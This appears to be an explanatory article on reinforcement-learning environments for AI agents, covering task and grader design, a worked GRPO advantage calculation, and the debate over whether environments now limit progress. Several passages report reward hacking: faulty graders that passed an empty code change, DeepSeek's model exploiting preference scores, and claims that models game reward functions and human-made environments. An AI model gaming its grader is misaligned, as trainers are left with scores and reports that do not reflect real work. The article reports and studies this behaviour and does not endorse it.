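# Reinforcement learning environments for training AI agents, and how closely they must match real use

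## What an RL environment is and how a model learns from one

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks. A program scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment is the software world in which the model makes these attempts. It determines which actions the model can take, what the model observes, and what effect each action has. AI companies now use environments to train language models as agents, which carry out work over many steps by running commands, calling tools or clicking through an application.

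Startups and data suppliers now build environments and sell them to AI labs. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at startups and labs for the research group Epoch AI, call making environments and tasks a key bottleneck for further progress, though some of their interviewees sell them for a living. People in the field disagree about that bottleneck, and about how closely a training environment has to resemble the setting where the agent will work. Both disagreements are ultimately about what a model can learn from a scored attempt.

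### The parts of an environment

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) uses a running example that contains every important part of an RL environment. The model works in a Linux container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system with its own files and running programs. A web service in the container fails to start because of a fault in its configuration file. The model receives a written request to get the service running again, and when it has finished, a test checks whether the service responds.

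The *task* consists of the goal (the written request), the starting state (the container with its fault) and the *grader* (the test). The *state* is whatever the container holds at a given moment. *Actions* are shell commands, and the model observes the text that each command prints. The *harness* is a program that connects the model to the container. It shows the model the record so far, extracts the next command from the model's reply, runs it and appends the output to the record. The harness also determines which tools the model has, what happens when the record becomes too long for the model to take in, and how many turns an attempt may last. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, points out that an agent can develop different skills with a limit of 5 turns than with a limit of 600.

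Harbor's *Task Structure* describes one framework's format, in which a task is a folder containing an instruction file, a recipe for building the container, and a test script that writes a number to a reward file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The folder can also include a reference solution.

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, trained models on 3,255 machine-written terminal tasks of this sort. In their set-up, a set of tests first confirms that the container is in the intended starting state. The model then writes some reasoning and one command. The harness runs the command in a shell that stays open throughout, so that edited files and running programs persist, and returns the output and whether the command succeeded. In the web-service case, the model might check the service's status, read the error log, find a wrong port number in the configuration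 file, correct it, restart the service and request a page to test it. The loop ends when the model signals that it is done, or after 16 turns. The final tests, which the model has never seen, then run. The whole attempt receives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't, with no partial credit.

A grader includes the conditions under which its tests run, because the same work can pass under one set of conditions and fail under another. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for training coding agents. When an agent stops, the system extracts its code changes and applies them in a second container, where the tests run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with known fixes, 15 of the known-good fixes received different verdicts depending on the run conditions, 11 of them when the container had no outbound network access. The Amazon team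 therefore checks before training that each task's reference fix passes and that an empty change fails. For two tasks the empty change passed, so a model would have received full reward without changing any code.

Researchers have a standard formal description for such a world, the partially observable Markov decision process. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, apply it to language-model agents. Its main elements, matched to the example, are:

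- states $\mathcal{S}$: every condition the container could be in;
- actions $\mathcal{A}$: every command the model could issue;
- transitions $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$: how likely each next state is, given the current state and the action;
- observations $\mathcal{O}(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$: what the model gets to see, here the printed output;
- reward $\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t)$: the score, here 0 until the final test.

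"Partially observable" means that the model sees only the output of the commands it runs, not the whole container. It therefore has to choose each action based on the entire history of the attempt. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount on later ones. When the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end and nothing is discounted, the expected sum is the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed.

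In classical RL, as Barber and Denain note, the environment includes the reward function and the range of starting states. People in the industry use the word more loosely. Some mean a single container with one task, and others mean a collection of containers with many tasks. A code repository often has just one task, while a copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds. Counts of "environments" from different suppliers therefore can't be compared unless we know which sense each supplier uses.

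### One training step

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO rates each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task.

Suppose the model tries the web-service repair eight times, each time in a fresh copy of the same broken container. Two attempts end with the service responding and six do not, so the scores are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

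$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The spread (the standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433.$$

Each success therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the spread gives +1.62 and −0.54, which changes nothing of substance.)

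The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights so that everything the model wrote in the two successful attempts becomes somewhat more probable, and everything it wrote in the six failures somewhat less. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt carries the same advantage, so the update also reinforces any pointless commands in a successful repair and discourages a correct diagnosis in a failed one. Separating useful steps from useless ones takes many attempts, and works because the useful ones turn up more often among the successes. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a variant that scores each step of a solution, and it did better on mathematics than a single score at the end. Agent environments mostly provide only the end score, but Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that this lets GRPO carry over from single answers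 to whole multi-step attempts without modification.

Two mechanisms keep an update from changing the model too much. The first caps how far a token's probability can move before the update gains nothing from moving it further. With the usual cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised the upper cap to 28% because the usual one barely restrains tokens that are already likely but holds back unlikely ones, and new behaviour has to come from the unlikely ones. The second mechanism is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Both the DAPO team and Gandhi and colleagues left it out.

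*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's best-known use of the method, which was to train the model R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts in total, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Gandhi and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, which typically trains a second network to predict the expected score instead of taking a group average. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports a GRPO run that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread. In the example, that would leave advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by a small spread inflates the advantages, which gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all attempts get the same score. Skipping the division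 avoids this, but it also gives less weight to a rare success on a hard task, which may be the attempt most worth learning from.

### Why the pass rate matters

If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every score would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The model would have learned nothing from that task in that step, even though the trainer had run eight full attempts.

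This problem is routine, and it grows as training succeeds. The DAPO team found that the number of questions their model always got right kept rising during the run. They responded by sampling until each batch contained only questions with mixed results. This was the last of five changes they added one after another to plain GRPO, and it brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50% on the 2024 AIME.

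Sampling until results are mixed can take many attempts. If a model's pass rate on a task is $p$, the expected number of attempts before the group holds at least one success and one failure is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). At a pass rate of 50% that is 3 attempts. At 2% or 98% it is about 50.

Hard tasks are still usable if the group is large enough. If the model passes a task 2% of the time, the chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is $0.98^{64}$, or about 0.27, so a group of 64 contains at least one success about 73% of the time. The chance is only 15% for a group of 8 and 92% for a group of 128. When exactly one of the 64 attempts succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13. That one attempt therefore has a very strong influence on the model's update, which is useful if it solved the problem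 but harmful if it passed only because the test was faulty.

These figures fit what practitioners told Barber and Denain. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no attempt solves might be impossible, and nobody can tell from the scores alone. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some of the 0% tasks become solvable later, and retiring a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. Zhang explains the same idea using variance. If a task is scored 1 or 0 and its pass rate is $p$, the variance of the score is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when the pass rate is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. On this view, the trainer should keep tasks with a middling pass rate for the model in training, and re-measure as the model improves.

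A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it. Gandhi and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on their terminal tasks, and it solved roughly half of the retained ones in all 16 attempts. o3 could have learned nothing from those tasks through GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, started at 4.0% on tasks from the same generator and had much to learn. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful for training as models improve, which is one reason demand for new tasks continues.

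Comparing attempts in groups is another reason so much of this training happens in copies of real environments. Every attempt in a group must start from the same state, and a real customer's request can't be rerun 64 times from the same point. Liu and colleagues note that data from deployed products consist mostly of single attempts. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that learns from one attempt per task, partly for this reason and partly because a group has to wait for its slowest attempt. If such methods become common, resettable copies will matter less. For now they are the norm, and they require many containers. The Amazon system created 3.1 million of them for 122 training runs in two weeks.

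### What each kind of training takes from people

RL on graded tasks usually comes after other kinds of training, each of which draws on people in a different way.

| Kind of training | What people supply | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, mostly written for other purposes | Predict the next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen examples of good behaviour | Imitate the examples |
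| RL from human preferences | Judgements of which answer is better | Produce answers that score well with a second model trained on those judgements |
| RL on graded tasks | Tasks, environments and graders | Act in ways that pass the grader |

The second and fourth rows differ in whose behaviour the model learns from. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples from outside the model and weights them equally, while RL uses the model's own attempts and their scores to decide whether and how strongly to reinforce each one. Sampling new attempts as the model changes also helps. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on correct answers sampled once from the starting model with training on correct answers sampled from the current model. The two methods performed similarly early on, but the second did clearly better later, when the model had moved away from its starting point.

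RL from human preferences, the method that made early chatbots agreeable, also uses the model's own output, but usually in a much simpler environment. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes it as a one-step process in which the model receives a prompt, gives a response, and the episode ends. Nothing the model does changes what it sees next, whereas every command it runs in the container may.

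Real pipelines mix all four. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL with rule-based graders, which compared final answers with known ones or ran code against test cases. DeepSeek used no human-written reasoning because it hypothesized that human patterns might limit what the model would find. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through its reasoning. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, another round of supervised fine-tuning, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, made the judgements behind the 66,000 comparisons used for helpfulness. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led the model to exploit them.

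Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* that fixed datasets made by people are expensive and limited by human knowledge, so only interaction can take agents further. R1-Zero supports part of this argument. It is good evidence that a model can improve a great deal on problems with checkable answers without being shown worked solutions. But people still wrote most of the text used to pretrain the model, and they had to come up with the questions and a reliable way to check the answers.

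Environments can also produce data for supervised fine-tuning. A lab can run a strong model in the container, keep a successful repair and train another model to imitate it. This requires only one good attempt, whereas RL needs several attempts with different scores. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean towards this use because running RL at large scale is difficult.

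### From games and robots to office software

RL is much older than language models, and its early environments were games and physics simulators. In an Atari game, the on-screen score served as the reward. MuJoCo, a physics engine, let researchers train simulated robots without risking damage to real ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes OpenEnv, a shared standard for language-model environments that copies the simple programming interface of Gymnasium, a toolkit from that older tradition. The *reset* command starts a new attempt and returns the first observation. The *step* command carries out one action and returns the new observation, the reward and whether the attempt is over. The action might be a joystick move in a game or a piece of code in a coding environment, where the observation is whatever the code prints.

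Agents can now take a wider range of actions. Older simulators had a fixed list of actions and fixed rules, as Li and colleagues point out, while a language model can type any command and the container will respond.

Barber and Denain date the current wave to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Mathematics hardly needs an environment, since the model can think and answer. Coding needs somewhere to run the code, and fixing a fault in an existing repository needs files, tools and a test suite. Labs then moved to computer use, where the agent clicks and types in imitations of real websites and applications. Barber and Denain's examples include a copy of Airbnb in which the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates, and a copy of Excel in which it must build a pivot table from raw data.

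The interviewees reported the most growth in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides from a brief. One founder expected such environments to "explode". The founder sells environments and so has an interest in that forecast, but growth in this direction is plausible because labs want agents for work that companies will pay for. Grading office work can be harder than checking whether a web service responds, because several sets of slides may meet the same brief, some much better than others.

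### New tasks and new environments

An agent that has learned to repair one web service might also be able to repair another, or to do a quite different kind of task. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, formally define these as two separate abilities. For the first, they split the tasks of one environment into two separate sets, train on one and test on the other. For the second, they split the environments themselves and test only in those absent from training. In their experiments, they trained a model in one of four text-based worlds (a shopping site, a box-pushing puzzle, a household and a science laboratory) and tested it in the other three.

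In the running example, a new task in a known environment would be a container in which a different program fails for a different reason, while the shell, commands and output format stay the same. A new environment would be something like Zhang's second example, in which the agent handles a shop's returns. The agent has to follow a written policy, talk to a simulated customer and call tools that look up orders and issue refunds, and the grader then inspects the shop's database. Most of what the agent learned about log files doesn't help there, though habits such as checking its work before declaring the job done might.

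The line between the two is blurrier than the definitions suggest. Liu and colleagues count a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as staying in the same domain, although the sites differ. Gains from training can also differ widely between sets of terminal tasks. One of Gandhi and colleagues' models, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from the generator that had produced its training tasks, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of harder terminal tasks that people wrote and selected. Both tests count as generalization in the everyday sense, but according to Liu and colleagues, much of the reported evidence that RL generalizes concerns only new tasks of a familiar kind.

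## The case that environments are now the scarcest input

If training on one kind of task mainly improves a model at similar tasks, a lab that wants a broadly capable agent has to train it on many kinds of tasks and needs environments for all of them. Several researchers and companies argue that the need to build these environments now limits progress more than the supply of text or computing power does. The most detailed version of the argument comes from Mechanize, a startup that sells RL environments to leading AI labs and so benefits if the labs accept it. Researchers with other interests have also argued for parts of it.

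### What text leaves out

People mostly write down what they concluded or produced, and leave out how they got there. A code repository will contain the corrected configuration file for a broken web service, but usually not the wrong guesses and failed commands that came before it. Some text does record these steps, such as forum threads where people debug a problem together, but there is far less of it. An agent needs this material because its work consists of deciding what to do after each result.

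*How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) compares automating software engineering in 2025 to training GPT-4 in 1980. All the text available in 1980 would have been nowhere near enough to train GPT-4, even with unlimited computing power. The three, who founded Mechanize, think the internet held enough text for a model to master language but not enough to make it a reliable agent.

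A lab could pay experts to record their work step by step and train a model to imitate the recordings. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. David Silver led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern RL. They suggest that an agent trained on expert reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got past each view by testing ideas against the world. Imitation doesn't strictly limit a model to human ability, since the model can combine knowledge from many people that no single person has. But the training only rewards a model for matching its examples,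 so any improvement on them is a by-product.

Silver and Sutton give strong evidence that graded practice can take a system past human examples when the score is reliable. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step, and later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. In both cases a program could check success with certainty, so the examples are weaker evidence about work such as making slides, where the score is often unreliable.

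### Six years of tasks

Labs had a practical reason to want more of this training. Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. They add that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from larger pretraining runs over the same period. They also point out that pretraining had the whole internet to draw on, while nobody has yet assembled an equivalent collection of tasks for RL.

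Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, tried to put a size on the gap. They measured a collection of tasks by how long a person would need to do them all. DeepSeek-R1, they wrote, trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that makes

$$600{,}000 \times 5 \text{ minutes} = 50{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 5.7 \text{ years}$$

of continuous effort, day and night. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years. For comparison, they estimated that people would need tens of thousands of years to write the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. That is about right if people write continuously at 20 words a minute, which gives some 21,000 years.

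They then asked how many tasks a lab would need if it spent as much computing power on RL as on pretraining a frontier model. The compute for RL is roughly the number of tasks, times the number of passes through them, times the attempts at each task per pass, times the compute per attempt. Suppose the passes and the attempts stay as they were for R1, and the compute per attempt grows in line with the time a person would need. Total task time then has to grow as fast as total compute. Barnett and colleagues put R1's RL stage at $6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and the larger run at $6 \times 10^{26}$, which gives

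$$6 \text{ years} \times \frac{6 \times 10^{26}}{6 \times 10^{23}} = 6{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

They estimated the likely order of magnitude at about 10,000 years, close to the estimates they cite for the total human work on the game *GTA V* or Windows Server 2008.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, as its source acknowledges. A lab that made 64 attempts at each task, instead of R1-Zero's 16, could use the same compute on 1,500 years of tasks. The count of 600,000 problems also looks high. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of 32 questions leave room for at most 332,800 different ones, and if R1 saw a similar number, the estimate falls by nearly half. With both changes, the answer is around 800 years. "Thousands of years" is therefore a loose figure, but the conclusion holds because 800 years is still far more than R1 had.

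Later collections of tasks haven't obviously closed the gap. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. If each task took a person an hour (an assumption made only to give a sense of scale), they would add up to less than three years of continuous work. Adding longer tasks would close the gap faster than adding more short ones.

The shortage is one of quality as well as volume. Erdil and colleagues called the environments of 2025 rudimentary, and asked readers to imagine learning software engineering without internet access or standard tools, and with no more than two colleagues. The connector that let models use the chat program Slack, for example, didn't support search. Grading was also incomplete. A test suite can show whether a code change works, but not whether other engineers could maintain it, or whether the agent understood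 a customer who had no full specification in mind. Erdil and colleagues predicted in May 2025 that a lack of realistic environments would soon "severely" limit RL on checkable tasks.

Labs still spend much less on environments than on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. Environments could still be the bottleneck if extra money doesn't quickly buy more of them. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the quality labs require. Mechanize makes the related argument that labs waste compute when they train on cheap tasks.

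### From broad text to broad practice

The title of Barnett and colleagues' essay refers to a change in how people used language models. Before GPT-3, developers would pretrain a model on general text and then fine-tune it separately for translation, summarizing or another task. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and often did it better than models fine-tuned for it. Barnett and colleagues thought RL in 2025 was still at the pre-GPT-3 stage. Labs trained on narrow tasks in specialized environments, and performance dropped quickly outside them. They expected labs to move to thousands of varied environments and produce agents that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. In the earlier essay, they called the weak generalization of RL "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem".

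This is the least secure step in the argument. GPT-3 showed that training on broad text can produce general ability with language, which makes a similar effect in RL plausible but doesn't establish it. The effect may not carry over, because the two kinds of data differ. Millions of people wrote the internet for their own purposes, so its text is varied without anyone having planned it, whereas a set of environments contains only what its builders thought to include. Predicting text also gives a model something to learn from at every token, while an attempt at a task may last an hour and produce a single score. A model may therefore not learn similar amounts from a year of task time and a year of writing. Researchers can test this step directly by varying the number of training environments.

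### Replication training

Pretraining language models was possible only because the training text already existed. Barnett and colleagues wanted RL to use existing material too, so they proposed that models practise by rebuilding existing software. They called this *replication training* and predicted it would be the next paradigm in AI.

Each task consists of a detailed specification and a reference implementation, meaning a working copy of the original program. The model has to write a program that behaves identically. If the original is a command-line tool that encrypts files with an obscure algorithm, for example, the grader can run both programs on the same files and compare the outputs, so nobody has to judge whether the code is good. Barnett and colleagues suggested starting with small tools like this and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

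They argued that such tasks would exercise abilities that models lacked. Rebuilding a 10,000-line encryption tool requires reading long instructions accurately and staying precise throughout a job that might take a person months. It also requires finding one's own earlier mistakes, because a program that only looks finished will produce the wrong output.

They also conceded that good tests would still take substantial engineering effort, since two programs can agree on every input the grader tries but differ on others. They acknowledged that exact copying is rare in ordinary software work, although engineers do sometimes move a program to a new platform or rewrite an outdated system. They doubted that replication training would lead to full automation of labour. It might produce agents that complete complex projects from a precise design, but not agents that are good at management or at planning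 outside narrow areas of software. A model may also have seen the original program's code during pretraining, in which case it could pass partly from memory. Using obscure programs reduces that risk but leaves fewer programs to copy.

### Experience of the real world

Silver and Sutton, whom people often cite in support of building more environments, want something rather different from what vendors mostly sell. They describe agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, instead of from short, separate attempts. Such an agent could accept a setback now for a better result much later. Its rewards would come from measured consequences, such as exam results for a teaching agent or the strength of a new material for a research agent.

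A single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user guide what is measured. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network would select some combination of the available signals, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, to score progress. It would then adjust that selection over time based on how satisfied the user is. They say this could let a small amount of human data support a large amount of learning.

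On this view, rewards aren't scarce once an agent is connected to the world, because costs, error rates, sales and yields can all serve as rewards. Learning is limited by time and by access to the world. Silver and Sutton note that a drug trial can't be completed overnight, however capable the agent that designed it. They are also wary of simulation, because earlier RL systems, they write, mastered many games and simulated tasks but never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones. Their essay therefore supports the claim that agents need to practise, but gives less support to the claim that labs need thousands more replicas of office software.

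### Karpathy's qualified support

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the scarcity argument in an August 2025 post, which *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces. He wrote that internet text mattered most for pretraining, conversations written by contract workers mattered most for supervised fine-tuning, and environments now matter most for RL because they let a model act and see what happens. He didn't expect the two older kinds of data to go away. The Decoder reported that he saw the main challenge as building a large, varied and high-quality set of environments. In the same period, he called reward functions "super sus" because models can easily game them, and said that people learn by much more powerful methods that nobody has yet properly invented for machines.

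He explained these doubts that October to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy called RL "terrible", though he said what came before it was much worse. He mainly complained that a single final score reinforces mistakes along with useful steps, which he compared to sucking supervision through a straw. A person who solved the same problem, he said, would go back over the work and decide which parts had gone well.

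Karpathy disagrees with Mechanize here. If models learn little from each attempt because the algorithm is crude, a better algorithm could extract more from the environments labs already have, easing the shortage without anyone building more. He expected major algorithmic improvements. Mechanize's founders accept that current algorithms learn much less efficiently than the human brain, but they bet on more and better data because large-scale training has repeatedly beaten clever design.

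In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee, and that fixing this would take about a decade. By April 2026, he regarded December 2025 as a turning point, after which he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected an agent's code (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). He attributed the uneven abilities of current models largely to RL environments. He said models do best where a program can check the result and labs have cared enough to build environments, and remain rough elsewhere. For example, a model that could reorganize a 100,000-line codebase might still advise him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though he would need to bring the car.

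This pattern would follow from the scarcity argument, but it could also have another cause. Karpathy's own example of a sudden gain is chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, which he attributed to chess data that OpenAI had added to pretraining. A lab can therefore improve a model in a subject it cares about through text as well as through practice. Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026 to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). The move fits his caveat that the older kinds of data still matter.

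### How much of an environment is human data

Environments contain a lot of human work, which talk of moving from human data to environments can obscure. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, began with 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 public repositories. A change was kept only if it came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the pull requests. Each task takes its problem, known solution and grading tests from an existing software project. In other fields, labs hire finance professionals, doctors and lawyers to devise tasks, write reference answers and draw up scoring guides.

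In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, the venture investor Brian Zhan objected that all the startups in this market sell "human feedback in a simulator". He argued that people form opinions instead of taking measurements, so models will be able to game the environments people make. He prefers companies that learn from physical results, such as Periodic Labs, which checks newly discovered materials by experiment. Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, makes the same comparison approvingly in *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, which calls environment construction "the new data labeling".

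RL also depends on human text, through the pretrained model. Karpathy learned this at OpenAI, where he worked on an early agent that was meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent had no pretrained model to start from, so it pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and almost never earned a reward to learn from. He now thinks the effort came far too early. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, which has already learned from text what a search box is for.

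Mechanize's founders accept this. Erdil and colleagues wrote that neither human data nor RL from a random start would have been enough on its own to produce o3, Claude 4 Opus or R1. They expect labs to train first on records of professionals at work, so that the model sometimes succeeds, and then to use RL. Their claim that environments are now the scarcest input doesn't require the other inputs to be useless.

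Silver and Sutton reply differently, saying in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience. They distinguish between a person judging an action before its effects are known and a person reporting the effects afterwards. An expert who rates a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was good is reporting a real outcome. By this standard, many commercial environments mix prejudgement with real outcomes. A test suite measures what code does when it runs, but an accountant's scoring guide for an expense report is mostly prejudgement, so Zhan's objection applies more strongly to it.

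Human effort also produces more training material when it goes into writing a task rather than recording a demonstration. A demonstration gives a model one example to copy, while a task with a sound grader can yield thousands of different attempts, some of them better than anything the task's author would have written. AlphaProof, for example, had a thousand machine-made proofs for every human one.

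Environments are largely made from human data, as the objection says, and this helps explain why they are scarce. Internet text was a by-product of things people were doing anyway. Tasks with dependable graders are a by-product in only a few places, such as software projects with good tests. Elsewhere, someone has to make them on purpose.

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue RL with "no pre-training, no human data", as its investor Sequoia Capital describes it in the announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. If this approach succeeds on open-ended work, it would show that RL can do without a pretrained model, and it would make environments even more important.

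### The predictions so far

Demand for environments has grown much as Mechanize's founders expected. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling them by January 2026. That July, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported that a large data supplier had bought one of these companies. The same week, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported an investment in another, whose backers included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Zhan, who is sceptical of most such startups, said that frontier labs were budgeting billions for environments. This shows that labs want environments badly, but not that they want them more than chips or better algorithms, which they are also buying as fast as they can.

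Barnett and colleagues also predicted agents that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. That forecast is harder to judge, partly because they said only that it would happen "soon". The models Karpathy described in April 2026 fell short of it, since they were brilliant at some things and foolish at others, but models have improved since then.

Replication training doesn't seem to have become the main method even at Mechanize, the company that proposed it. In an undated job advertisement, *Junior Software Engineer*, the company seeks people who will devise each task themselves and build its grader. On another undated page, it compares the tasks to take-home assessments for job applicants. Existing software has become an important raw material, as Barnett and colleagues expected, but developers use it in ways other than replication training. They extract tasks from old code changes, have models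 plant new bugs in working programs, and build imitations of popular websites for agents to click through.

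## The case that something else limits progress

Something other than a shortage of environments may limit labs' progress, even if they badly want more environments. A model may learn too little from each score for extra tasks to help much. It may also lack the ability to learn a job while doing it, which no number of practice tasks would make up for. Pretraining, the older source of progress, sped up sharply in 2026.

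### How much one score can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, measures what a model can learn in bits. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he points out that a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, however long the attempt took. It carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a pass rate of $p$, the average information in a score is

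$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.14 bits at 2%. When a model nearly always fails a task, one more failure is no surprise and teaches it almost nothing.

If an attempt runs to 100,000 tokens, the model gets only 0.00001 bits for each token it writes, even at the ideal pass rate of 50%. Pretraining gives it something to learn at every token. Ord starts from a maximum of about 16 bits per token, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and lowers this to about 3 bits because a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next. On these figures, pretraining offers 300,000 times as much information per token as a task with a 50% pass rate, and about two million times as much as one with a 2% pass rate. The gap widens as labs move to longer tasks. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who objects that a model practising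 on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month.

These are limits on what a model could learn, though, and some bits are far more useful than others. Ord himself notes that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is not. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, made about 5.3 million attempts in training, so pass-or-fail scores could have given it at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, that equals 1.8 million tokens of pretraining text, roughly a dozen novels. Adding that much text to pretraining would be unlikely to produce R1-Zero's large gain in competition mathematics. The scores may have had such a large effect because they selected among abilities the model already had, though this is disputed.

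Finer grading would also raise the limit. A score that counts how many of 20 tests passed can carry up to $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. Ord accepts this in principle but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a more detailed score. Scoring each step of an attempt could supply more, if the steps can be graded reliably. Both approaches require more work on the environment. If Ord is right about the information limit, a lab has reason to shift its spending from large numbers of pass-or-fail tasks toward well-graded ones.

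Ord also partly agrees with Mechanize about the consequences. He guesses that RL's low information yield limits the breadth of a model's skills, not their depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. GPT-3 and GPT-4 surprised their makers with abilities nobody had aimed for, and Ord expects fewer such surprises as labs rely more on RL. Mechanize's founders also think that RL in 2025 produced narrow skills. They expect thousands of varied environments to fix this, whereas Ord thinks it will be hard to avoid as long as models learn from long attempts that each receive a single score.

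### What more RL compute buys

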